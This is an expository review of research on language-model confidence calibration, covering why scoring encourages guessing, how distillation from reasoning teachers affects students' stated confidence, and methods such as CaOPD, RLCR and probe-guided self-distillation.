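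Zhan and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning rewards teachers for guessing and that students inherit the resulting overconfidence through distillation, but they did not measure confidence in either model. As evidence, they point to a large gap between how often at least one of 16 answers is right and how often the most common answer is right. However, across the three knowledge tests and two students, the gap was narrower after the harmful distillation in four cases and at most about a point wider in the other two. A wide gap also means that a student's answers disagree with one another, so its confidence would be lower if measured by self-consistency.

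### Why ordinary scoring rewards a guess

The idea that rewards encourage guessing comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which argues that most tests give a model no reason to admit ignorance. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that declines when unsure, so developers who train or select models by such scores will favour guessing.

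Kang and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning show how much the scoring matters. They gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. In one version, declining also cost 3 points, so any chance of being right made a guess worthwhile. In the other, declining cost nothing, and answering paid only if

2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, or p > 60%,

where p is the chance of being right. As questions became less familiar, the first model guessed more and the second declined more.

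If the teacher always answers, every training example contains an answer, so the student could easily learn to always answer too. That would not necessarily make the student overconfident, because the scoring argument gives it a reason to answer when it is only 10% confident but no reason to claim 90% confidence.

### Wrong more often, but still calibrated

One student can therefore hallucinate more than another and still be less overconfident. Suppose one student answers all 100 questions, gets 60 right and states 60% confidence each time. Another answers only 60 of them, gets 50 right and always states 98% confidence. The first gives 40 false answers but is perfectly calibrated, while the second gives 10 and is overconfident by about 15 percentage points. A developer who counted only false answers would prefer the second student, even though the first is better calibrated.

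Kang and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions show that a student can guess without becoming overconfident. When the right answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over the four options, the model's probabilities on unfamiliar test questions moved towards 25% each, which is the right confidence for a blind guess. When they chose unfamiliar training questions whose answers were all B or C, the probabilities of those two options moved towards 50% each. On a test with evenly spread answers, such a model would be about 25 percentage points overconfident, even though every training label was correct.

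Tang and Yang measured accuracy rather than confidence, but their sampling results suggest that the students may have been confident in wrong values. The students answered 13.1% of lookups correctly with a single attempt, and 32 attempts raised the share with at least one right answer to only 15.7%. If a student always got three of the four digits right and spread its probability evenly over the ten possibilities for the last, 32 attempts would include the right answer 97% of the time. The students may instead have been missing several digits in most of their wrong answers, so this evidence is only suggestive. It is consistent with the weak correction that reverse KL gives students that are confident in wrong values.

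On open questions, a student with well-calibrated probabilities can still make up an answer. A student that spreads its probability over 50 possible founders of a company will still name one of them if every answer in its training was a name.

### Training on "I don't know"

If the habit of guessing comes from training data in which every question has an answer, adding examples of declining should weaken it. Kang and colleagues tried this on trivia questions by replacing the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". The model then declined more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead used "I don't know" as the answer to the same number of randomly chosen questions, familiarity no longer affected how often the model declined. So examples of declining can weaken the habit, but only if they use questions that the model itself cannot answer.

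In distillation, the developer should therefore test the student rather than the teacher to choose which questions to label "I don't know", as Allahyar and colleagues did for GLiDE. It is less clear when to test, because a student tested before training may fail on questions it could soon learn to answer, and labelling all of those "I don't know" would teach it to decline too often.

A model that declines more often also gives fewer useful answers. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of making long answers more factual, using models that still reason first. Training Qwen3-8B to abstain cut its average score on five tests from 65.6 to 30.2. The score combines the share of claims that are true with the number of true claims, and an answer with no true claims gets zero. An honest refusal therefore scores the same as a complete fabrication, which is the kind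 of scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The drop shows that the model became less informative, not that it made more false claims.

Luo and colleagues' own method lets the model keep part of an answer. They checked the claims in each reasoning step against web searches, labelled the step reliable or unreliable, and trained the model to write these labels itself and base its answer on the reliable steps. Qwen3-8B's score rose to 69.1, and on-policy distillation from a stronger teacher trained the same way raised it to 70.6. A student that answers directly has no steps to label. It could still leave doubtful claims out of a long answer, but if the answer is a single name, the student can only give the name or decline to answer.

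## Whether a model can judge its chances before it reasons

A reasoning teacher can attempt a problem before deciding whether to answer or decline, but a student that answers directly can use only the question and its own activations. How much the student loses depends on how much of the teacher's uncertainty came from the attempt rather than existing before it.

### Two probabilities of being right

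Zhang and colleagues use Z for the extra context in the teacher's prompt. Here, Z is a reasoning trace together with the answer it reaches. Before reasoning, the best possible confidence is again μ(X) = P(R = 1 | X), the share of the model's attempts at question X that succeed. After reasoning, it is ν(X, Z) = P(R = 1 | X, Z), the chance that the attempt in Z succeeded.

Both confidences are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores can differ. The expected squared error of a calibrated confidence is the variance that remains in R, and the law of total variance splits that variance for each question:

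Var(R | X) = E[Var(R | X, Z) | X] + Var(ν(X, Z) | X).

Averaging over questions gives

Brier score before − Brier score after = E[Var(ν(X, Z) | X)].

The right-hand side measures how much the chance of success varies between attempts at the same question. Miscalibration is zero and accuracy is the same in both cases, so the whole difference is a loss of resolution. Giving up the trace therefore reduces discrimination whenever some attempts are visibly better than others, but it need not worsen calibration.

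Suppose that half of a model's questions are easy and half are hard. It gets 90% of the easy ones right, whatever it writes. On the hard ones, half of its attempts find a good approach and are right 90% of the time, while the rest go astray and are right 10% of the time. Before reasoning, its best confidence is 90% on an easy question and 50% on a hard one. After reasoning, it can say 90% or 10% on a hard question, depending on how the attempt went. (These numbers are invented.)

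| | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Direct-answer student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.090 | 0.125 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The first two Brier scores differ by 0.08. On half of the questions, 90% and 10% have a variance of 0.16 around 50%, and averaging over all the questions halves that to 0.08.

The identity compares two confidences in the same answers, but distillation also changes the answers. The student in the last column still gets 90% of the easy questions right but only 20% of the hard ones, and it states those figures as its confidence. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the teacher's did after reasoning, because its answers to the hard questions are now fairly reliably wrong.

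In practice, "given the question" has to mean given what the model can work out from the question in one pass. If a model always writes its most probable token, the question determines the trace and the answer, so the variance in the identity is zero, even though the model may be unable to predict what it will write. The identity still holds if X stands for the information available for the early judgement, provided that all of this information and more is available for the later one. But the identity describes the best use of that information, and a real model may judge its answers less accurately after reasoning than before.

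### Stated confidence before and after answering

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models for their percentage chance of solving a problem before they attempted it, then asked after they had answered how likely the answer was to be right. The models could write out their working, so the second estimate does not measure the confidence of a model that answers directly. The table shows results for two frontier models, both since superseded.

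| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

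On factual questions, answering first made little difference. Across five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, AUROC rose after answering in all 15 combinations of model and task, but only by 0.02 to 0.08, and the best model reached 0.71.

Claude's results on logic are in doubt. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) gives figures for the same two models that match these after rounding, except that Claude's ECE on logic after answering is 0.47 instead of 0.27, and GPT-5.4's ECE on logic before answering is 0.48 instead of 0.38. The later paper also reports that Claude's Brier score on logic rose from 0.316 before answering to 0.456 after, which fits an ECE of 0.47 much better than 0.27. If 0.47 is right, attempting the puzzles made Claude's confidence worse on every measure, even though it had more information by then.

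The 450-token cap on responses in *Beyond Calibration* may also explain the large gain in Claude's AUROC on mathematics. If the cap cut some solutions short, Claude could have given them low confidence simply because they were unfinished.

Early confidence was worst on obscure facts, where a model that answers without reasoning would need it most. Kale had native Marathi speakers write 201 questions about local events from Marathi news reports. Confidence stated before answering had an AUROC of 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and 0.56 for Claude, both close to chance, and an ECE of 0.42 and 0.38. For confidence stated after answering, AUROC was still only 0.58 and 0.62. The language was probably not the main problem, since translating ordinary trivia into Marathi raised the ECE of confidence stated before answering by only 0.01 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Claude.

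### Reading the signal from activations

A model may hold more information about its chances of answering correctly than its stated percentage conveys. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in six open models prompted for short answers, so the study is some of the closest evidence on models that answer directly. They recorded each model's activations at the end of the question, before it wrote anything. They subtracted the average activations on questions it got wrong from the average on questions it got right, and used the resulting direction as a probe. A question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

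One of the six models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, was prompted like the others, with no request to reason. A probe trained on trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.735 on new trivia, 0.825 on the birth years of notable people and 0.879 on which country a city is in. The model's stated confidence had lower AUROCs of 0.619, 0.605 and 0.577, respectively.

Much of the signal on trivia may reflect which questions are hard. A classifier that saw only the text of the question scored 0.790 at predicting R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's success on trivia, better than the probe. But the classifier's score fell to 0.663 on the city questions, so the activations do seem to contain information about what this particular model knows.

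The trivia probes failed on GSM8K's word problems, where AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 for all six models. In the five open models Kale tested, probes also helped least on mathematics. Compared with asking the model for a percentage, reading its activations before the answer raised AUROC by 0.11 on facts, 0.09 on logic and 0.05 on mathematics. It cut ECE by 0.18 on facts and 0.20 on logic, but by only 0.01 on mathematics.

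With *future confidence distillation*, Kale tries to make better predictions from the same early activations. Kale first trains a probe to predict correctness from the activations after the model has answered. That probe's output for each training question, a probability tᵢ, becomes the target for a second predictor, which uses only the activations from before the answer and minimises Σ (ĉᵢ − tᵢ)², where ĉᵢ is its own estimate. The teacher and student are two small predictors applied to the same unchanged model at different times. The table gives their average AUROC and that of an ordinary probe trained on pre-answer activations with right and wrong labels.

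| Task | Ordinary probe, before | Distilled predictor, before | Probe after answering | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 | 58% |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 | 72% |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 | 53% |

The shares in the last column come from the averages in the table. Kale reports 66%, 58% and 32% instead, perhaps from averaging each model's share.

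The ordinary probe and the distilled predictor use the same activations, so the extra signal must already have been there before the answer. The distilled predictor probably does better because, as with soft labels in general, a probability is a less noisy target than a single right or wrong outcome. Part of the apparent gap between judging before and after the answer therefore came from the weakness of the ordinary probe. In mathematics, even the probe that used activations from after the answer reached only 0.668, so judging too soon does not fully explain the poor early signal there.

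Kale also reports that, with only 25 training examples, the distilled predictor beat an ordinary probe trained on the same number. But the teacher probe was trained on the full set of about a thousand labelled answers, so this does not show that 25 labels are enough.

The distilled predictor was much better calibrated on questions similar to its training data. With 500 training examples, its average ECE was 0.19 on new questions from the same dataset, 0.27 on a different dataset in the same domain, and 0.56 across domains, such as from facts to mathematics. Kale had balanced the data to keep both right and wrong answers at or below 65%, so stating 50% every time would have given an ECE of at most 0.15. A predictor transferred to a new domain might still rank answers usefully, but a developer could not treat its stated probabilities as accurate.

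Longer reasoning may make success harder to predict. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict success on mathematics problems from activations recorded before the model wrote anything. As the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B increased from low to high, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% and the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. We would expect this fall from the identity if more of the outcome depends on what happens in the trace.

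The fall in AUROC is uncertain because it is averaged over three test sets, one of which has only 30 problems, and at high effort the model got just two of those wrong. A non-linear probe also recovered most of the loss, with an AUROC of 0.76. However, on a larger set of competition problems, the correlation between the linear probe's predictions and the model's success rate also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40. If the trend is real, a direct answerer's successes should be easier to predict than its teacher's, because it does less between reading the question and answering.

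Predictions from the same activations correlated more strongly with how hard people find a problem (0.83 to 0.87) than with how often the model solves it (0.40 to 0.64). This matters for a distilled student because the questions that are hard for it may not be the ones people struggle with. For example, multiplying two long numbers is routine for a person with a pencil, but a model that has to answer immediately may get it wrong.

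A little reasoning may be enough to recover part of the signal. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that probes can predict success within the first few tokens of a trace. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on a reasoning model's activations 48 tokens into its response. Among the 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, although only 45 of those answers were wrong.

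### Predicting the spread of answers

The probes so far needed an answer key. The estimator in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* does not, because it learns only from how a model's answers vary. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 training questions and converted every answer into a vector that represents its meaning. A small network then learned to predict the distribution of those vectors from the activations at the end of the question. Its uncertainty score is the entropy of the predicted distribution,

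H₂ = −log ∫ q(v)² dv,

where q(v) is the predicted density at answer vector v. The score is high when the network expects answers with many different meanings.

The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaged over seven models of 3 to 8 billion parameters that gave short answers.

| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted spread, before any answer | 0.708 | 0.623 |
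| Measured spread of 32 answers | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Semantic entropy, from grouping sampled answers by meaning | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Probe trained on correct answers | 0.771 | 0.679 |

Smoothing may have helped the network match the measured spread on trivia. When all 32 answers agree, the measured spread is zero even if they are wrong, but the network can still predict some spread because answers to similar questions varied. The network did less well on MMLU, where more questions need reasoning. The probe trained on correct answers did better on both trivia and MMLU.

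On trivia, the predicted distribution's density at the answer a model gave separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62. This is roughly what one would expect from an estimate of μ(X), which measures how risky a question is but gives little information about which attempts succeeded. The entropy is also not a probability of being right, so a developer would still need some questions with known answers to turn it into a calibrated confidence.

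### Training a model to state both confidences

*CALIBER* uses reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model to state its confidence before its reasoning trace and again after its answer. The model attempts each problem 32 times. Squared-error rewards favor a first confidence close to the share of those attempts that succeeded, and a second confidence close to 1 if the attempt it belongs to was right and 0 if it was wrong.

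The paper argues that each number needs its own target, and supports this by swapping the two. The mathematics suggests that only half of the swap aims at the wrong quantity. For an early confidence p,

E[(p − R)² | X] = (p − μ(X))² + Var(R | X),

so scoring it against the outcome of a single attempt still makes μ(X) the best thing to state. The target is only noisier. Scoring the late confidence against the group's success rate, however, also makes μ(X) the best thing to state, and the model then has no reason to use what it learned from the trace.

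The published comparison covers only the late confidence, where the wrong target should do the most harm. On TriviaQA, swapping the targets raised ECE from 0.082 to 0.128 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.111 to 0.256 for a 30-billion-parameter model. On mathematics problems like those in training, the swap hurt the larger model but slightly improved the smaller one's ECE, from 0.028 to 0.024.

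Early confidence is more relevant for a model that answers directly, but the paper's main results leave it out. An appendix gives its average for right and wrong answers, which allows a rough check. The 7-billion-parameter model's early confidence was close to its accuracy on average. It was about 75% on the mathematics problems, where accuracy was 78%, and about 59% on TriviaQA, where accuracy was 63%. But the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was smaller before reasoning than after, at 16 points versus 29 on mathematics and 13 versus 27 on TriviaQA. As in the invented example, judging early worsened discrimination more than calibration.

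The result did not hold for difficult facts or for the larger model. On SimpleQA, the smaller model's confidence before reasoning averaged about 37%, but only 5% of its answers were right. The 30-billion-parameter model stated about 88% confidence before reasoning on the same test, whether its answer turned out right or wrong. Another model of that size, trained to state its confidence only before reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.57 across four test sets.

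These failures may come from the training method rather than from a lack of information. The method is a form of GRPO, which compares attempts with one another, and all the attempts in a comparison share one target for the early confidence. If the model states nearly the same number each time, the rewards hardly differ and it learns little from them. To counter this, *CALIBER* trains only the early confidence for the first 100 to 400 steps, but this evidently does not always work. Supervised training on the measured success rates would not have this problem.

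### When the signal stays inside the model

Even a strong internal signal may have no effect on what a model writes. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. A linear probe detected these errors from the activations with an AUROC above 0.98, but the models almost never expressed doubt. When they had to give a confidence score, they gave scores near the top or bottom of the scale, and the high-scored answers were wrong about as often as the low-scored ones.

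The probe also failed to predict which errors would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. But Goel and colleagues had trained it to detect the planted errors, and a probe trained to predict failure might have done better. Noticing an error in the text is also a different task for a model from predicting its own errors. The experiment does show that a signal can be easy to read from the activations yet be missing from the answer and the stated confidence.

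## Whether training on the student's own success rate repairs its stated confidence

A developer can train a model to put such a signal into words by fine-tuning it on examples that state the right number. Zhang and colleagues, who argued that better-informed teachers make students overconfident, have a method for this. Xi and colleagues, who found a well-calibrated signal in the activations of reasoning models, have one too. Both groups therefore accept that training can improve stated confidence, but they disagree about which number the student should learn to write. Researchers also disagree about whether such training reduces accuracy. Nearly all the students in these experiments still write some reasoning before they answer.

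### CaOPD: overwriting the confidence score

Zhang and colleagues call their method calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD). It modifies self-distillation with an informed teacher, as in SDFT and SDPO. For each training question:

1. The student writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence score.
2. The student attempts the question K times without help, and a program checks each attempt. The share of right answers, μ̂ = (1/K) Σ Rₖ, estimates the student's chance of success.
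3. The developer replaces the confidence score in the student's text with μ̂.
4. The developer also puts μ̂ into the solution in the teacher's prompt, which would otherwise end with a score near 1.0.
5. Training lowers the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher at every token of the edited text, as in ordinary self-distillation.

The confidence score comes after the reasoning and the answer, so editing it in the student's text does not change the loss on any earlier token. The student should therefore learn to solve problems about as well as it would have without CaOPD.

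The edit to the teacher's prompt probably matters more than the other edit. At the first digit of the score, the loss compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible token, and neither set of probabilities depends on which digit comes next in the student's text. The method therefore relies on the teacher to copy the 0.4 from its prompt, because otherwise the teacher will not favour 0.4 over 1.0.

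One printed example is a request for the text of Proverbs 18:24. The right response was to call a Bible-lookup tool with only the book, chapter and verse. A student trained with ordinary SDFT and one trained with CaOPD both added a Bible version and a language, so both calls were wrong. The SDFT student stated a confidence of 1.00, and the CaOPD student stated 0.10.

CaOPD keeps estimating the student's success rate from fresh attempts, because a rate measured once before training would become too low as the student improved. This adds little computation to SDPO, which already samples several attempts at each question, but SDFT requires K more attempts per question. Zhang and colleagues tried values of K from 1 to 32 and found that eight was enough, while four or fewer left the student overconfident. If K is 1, the target is always 0 or 1, and a model that learns to write numbers as text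 does not average them. A student that succeeds half the time would be trained on "1.0" in half of its examples and "0.0" in the rest, but never on "0.5".

### How well CaOPD calibrates the student

The table compares CaOPD with ordinary SDFT. The last column, p(1 − p) where p is accuracy, is the Brier score the student would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

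| Model and task | Training | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap (points) | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science | SDFT | 49.1% | 48.1 | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.250 |
| | CaOPD | 50.0% | −11.8 | 0.266 | 0.281 | 0.250 |
| Qwen, tool use | SDFT | 67.6% | 32.0 | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.219 |
| | CaOPD | 70.6% | −0.7 | 0.228 | 0.242 | 0.208 |
| Olmo, science | SDFT | 45.2% | 43.0 | 0.429 | 0.423 | 0.248 |
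| | CaOPD | 44.8% | 8.1 | 0.176 | 0.260 | 0.247 |
| Olmo, tool use | SDFT | 67.6% | 30.5 | 0.304 | 0.303 | 0.219 |
| | CaOPD | 72.1% | 17.0 | 0.177 | 0.186 | 0.201 |

CaOPD greatly reduced overconfidence in every case without a clear loss of accuracy. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the overconfidence gap fell from 32.0 points to −0.7. But ECE fell only to 0.228, so the student was still overconfident on some requests and underconfident on others, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the gap.

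The small test may account for part of that ECE. Every tool-use accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/68, which suggests the test had 68 requests. On a test that small, a perfectly calibrated model that spread its scores over ten bins would have an ECE of around 0.1. The three-point gain in accuracy would also amount to only two requests.

In three of the four cases, the CaOPD student's Brier score was worse than if it had stated its overall accuracy every time. Its confidence scores did contain information, since SPR rose in all four cases (from 0.085 to 0.555 for Qwen on tool use), but they were too inaccurate for that information to make up the difference. CaOPD did better when combined with SDPO. All four Brier scores were then better than those from always stating overall accuracy, and accuracy was at most 0.4 points below that of SDPO alone.

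Zhang and colleagues also claim that CaOPD teaches a "generalizable meta-skill" of reporting uncertainty, but their transfer results are weak. When they trained Qwen on tool use and tested it on science, ECE was 0.358 with CaOPD and 0.599 with SDFT. The CaOPD student had become less confident overall, but it ranked its answers no better (SPR was 0.348, against 0.353 with SDFT). Its Brier score was 0.365, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%. When they trained on science and tested on tool use, the student's average stated confidence was 95.4%, compared with 97.1% before training, and its accuracy was 64.7%.

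Olmo's ranking improved on unfamiliar tasks, with SPR rising from 0.287 to 0.411 on science and from 0.360 to 0.428 on tool use. Training on the new task also helped. Qwen's ECE on science was 0.126 after CaOPD on tool use and then on science, lower than after science alone. A developer who wants usable scores on several kinds of task should probably include all of them in training.

### RLCR: rewarding calibration directly

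Reinforcement learning can train a model to state its confidence without giving it a target number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a right answer. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), an answer earns

R − (q − R)²,

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

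p² − (q − p)².

The first term grows with p, and the second is smallest when the model states q = p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability of being right.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, stated at 70% confidence, would score −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% confidence would score zero. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one can cause the same problem, even with the correctness term. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated at 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is again below the deliberate mistake's zero. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably bounded penalty avoids this.

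Qwen2.5-7B, now an old model, was trained either on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, or on mathematics. The model reasoned about the problem, answered, and then analysed its uncertainty in writing before giving a confidence score.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, ordinary RL | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, ordinary RL | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
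| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

By these figures, RLCR lowers accuracy on the training task by less than a point and has mixed effects elsewhere. But Zhang and colleagues say such methods impose a severe "capability tax". In their own runs, RLCR was 3.8 to 8.7 points less accurate than GRPO without a calibration reward. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, a Llama model trained with RLCR scored 27.2% on HotpotQA, compared with 30.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and it also scored lower on the three other question sets.

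Both papers that report larger losses propose a competing method, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The size of the loss may also depend on the task. For a perfectly calibrated model, raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward under RLCR, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary reward. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 under RLCR and 0.10 under the ordinary reward. RLCR therefore rewards improvement less on questions that the model usually fails. This can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model solved only 39.7% of the HotpotQA questions and RLCR lost little there.

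In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, RLCR did better on calibration than on accuracy. CaOPD with SDPO had the lower Brier score in all four cases, but it was also more accurate, which by itself lowers the score. Subtracting p(1 − p) from each score leaves CaOPD lower in three cases and RLCR lower for Qwen on science. On science, the two methods' ECEs were almost the same for Qwen (0.141 for CaOPD and 0.143 for RLCR), and RLCR's was slightly lower for Olmo.

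In a test relevant to students with less room to reason, Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model to skip its written analysis of uncertainty, though it still reasoned about the question. Output fell from 249 tokens to 113, and accuracy barely changed. ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.37 of ordinary reinforcement learning, so most of the improvement in calibration did not depend on the written analysis. They did not test the model without any reasoning.

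In a variant for mathematics, the model first learned to write those doubts by imitation, training on 500 of its own solutions, each with an analysis of uncertainty by DeepSeek-R1. On the other question sets, ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model forgot some of what it knew during this warm-up.

### Probe-SD: teaching the model to state a probe's score

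Xi and colleagues take the target confidence from the model's activations. Their method, probe-guided self-distillation (Probe-SD), published in September 2026, uses the probe they had trained to predict from the activations between the trace and the answer whether the answer is right. Qwen3-14B wrote 20 traces for each trivia question in the training set. The probe scored each trace, and the researchers replaced the model's stated confidence with that score.

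In one trace, the model named York, with 85% confidence, as the first British city to be a European City of Culture (the right answer is Glasgow). The probe gave this answer 66%, so the researchers changed the number to 66 both in the trace and after the answer. Another model then checked that the wording still fitted the number, to avoid examples where an answer is described as "definitely true" but scored at 35%. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 edited traces, with extra weight on the final score.

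They also trained students on other labels with the same procedure. The table gives results on TriviaQA and the average over three other sets of factual questions.

| Confidence in the training traces | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no new training | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.814 | 0.723 |
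| Success rate on the question | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Share of samples with the same answer | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.876 | 0.753 |
| Probe score for the trace | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.928 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.930 | 0.785 |

The student trained on the original model's confidence scores was almost as miscalibrated as that model, so fine-tuning alone did not repair confidence. All the students were about two points more accurate than the original model, a gain Xi and colleagues attribute to starting from the base model.

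### Why an accurate label can train a worse student

CaOPD uses the success rate as its target, and here that produced a student with about twice the ECE of Probe-SD on unfamiliar questions. Less accurate labels don't explain the difference, because the success rate predicted the model's accuracy on further samples from the training questions better than the probe did.

To find the cause, Xi and colleagues trained two hybrid students. For the first, they ranked the training traces by success rate but took the numbers from the probe. Its ECE on the other sets was 0.233, about the same as with success rates alone. For the second, they used the probe's ranking and took the numbers from the success rates, and its ECE was 0.145. So most of the benefit came from the probe's ranking.

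They suggest that the student can learn the probe's ranking because the probe computes it from the model's own activations. Success rates also reflect differences that those activations do not contain, and the student can only memorise these for each training question. Suppose a model always succeeds on one kind of question and always fails on another, equally common kind, but its activations do not distinguish the two. The success-rate labels are 100% and 0%, so on new questions the student writes 100% half the time and 0% the other half, at random, and its ECE is 0.5. A probe on the same activations labels both kinds 50%, and a student that writes 50% every time has an ECE of zero.

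As this explanation predicts, most of the difference in Brier score between the success-rate student and the second hybrid (92%) came from questions that the model got right less than 5% of the time. A success rate near zero is the correct label for such questions, but the student evidently had trouble recognising new questions of this kind.

The same pattern appeared on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The student trained on success rates had an ECE of 0.109, worse than the original model's 0.085, although the student's AUROC was higher. Training on the probe's labels instead gave an ECE of 0.023.

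It is unclear how much this counts against CaOPD, because Xi and colleagues did not test it. Their success rates came from the original model and stayed fixed, whereas CaOPD updates them as the student changes and trains on the student's own text. Still, CaOPD's weak transfer and poor Brier scores with SDFT are what one would expect if the student cannot predict the labels. A fair test would replace the success rates in CaOPD's training loop with probe scores.

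Probe-SD's probe needs an answer key for training. On a set of mathematics problems, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were inaccurate. It also misses confident misconceptions. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in all four orders of the options, the probe's average score was 0.67, and the students' stated confidence was also high.

### Uncertainty Distillation and direct answers

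Hager and colleagues' *Uncertainty Distillation* uses a target that depends on the answer as well as the question. The model answers each question many times, and the researchers count how often it gives each answer. They use an answer key to convert these shares into probabilities of being correct. For example, if answers with a 40% share are right 25% of the time, an answer with that share is assigned a probability of 25%. The probability determines which of the five confidence phrases follows the answer in training.

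Most of the published results concern answers given after reasoning, because the prompts for Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B asked for concise reasoning first. The researchers gave two smaller T5 models only the task's own instruction, so these presumably answered directly. Neither T5 model had learned from a reasoning teacher, but their results are useful evidence that a model can state an informative confidence without writing any reasoning first.

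For the T5 model that had not seen the questions before, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.667 for confidence based on token probabilities. For FLAN-T5, which had already trained on the questions, token probabilities did slightly better than stated confidence (0.892 against 0.873). Hager and colleagues do not report ECE because the confidence phrases have no obvious numerical values.

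Including wrong answers in the training data made the first model's confidence more informative but its answers less accurate. As the number of wrong answers allowed per question rose from none to three, AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.757 and accuracy fell from 52.9% to 44.7%. Even without wrong answers in the training data, the model's confidence was informative, unlike that of Cacioli's filtered student. This is probably because Hager and colleagues kept right answers that the model had rarely given, so some of their correct examples had low confidence.

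### Leaving the model alone and training a predictor

All of these methods change the model and therefore its answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, instead train a separate predictor that gives the confidence. The method needs no answer key because it uses agreement between the model's own answers as a stand-in for correctness. An earlier version of the paper, *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

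The reasoning model answers each question twice. Let B be 1 if the second answer matches the first and 0 if it does not, and let S be the probability that a new answer would match the first. One comparison says little about S for that question, but B is right on average. For any score U calculated from the first response,

E[B | U] = E[S | U],

so a predictor can learn S by pooling many questions. Zollo and colleagues train a small predictor on the model's activations at the end of the first response. They then fit a rising step function on a separate set of questions, which converts the predictor's output into the observed rate of agreement. In use, the model answers once and the predictor supplies the probability.

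Over 36 combinations of reasoning models and question sets, ECE averaged 0.083, compared with 0.268 for the models' stated confidence. On questions from a different language or dataset, ECE was 0.110, compared with 0.236. This took only 800 responses per combination. Discrimination improved modestly, with AUROC rising from 0.635 to 0.685. Sampling 100 answers to every test question gave an AUROC of 0.836.

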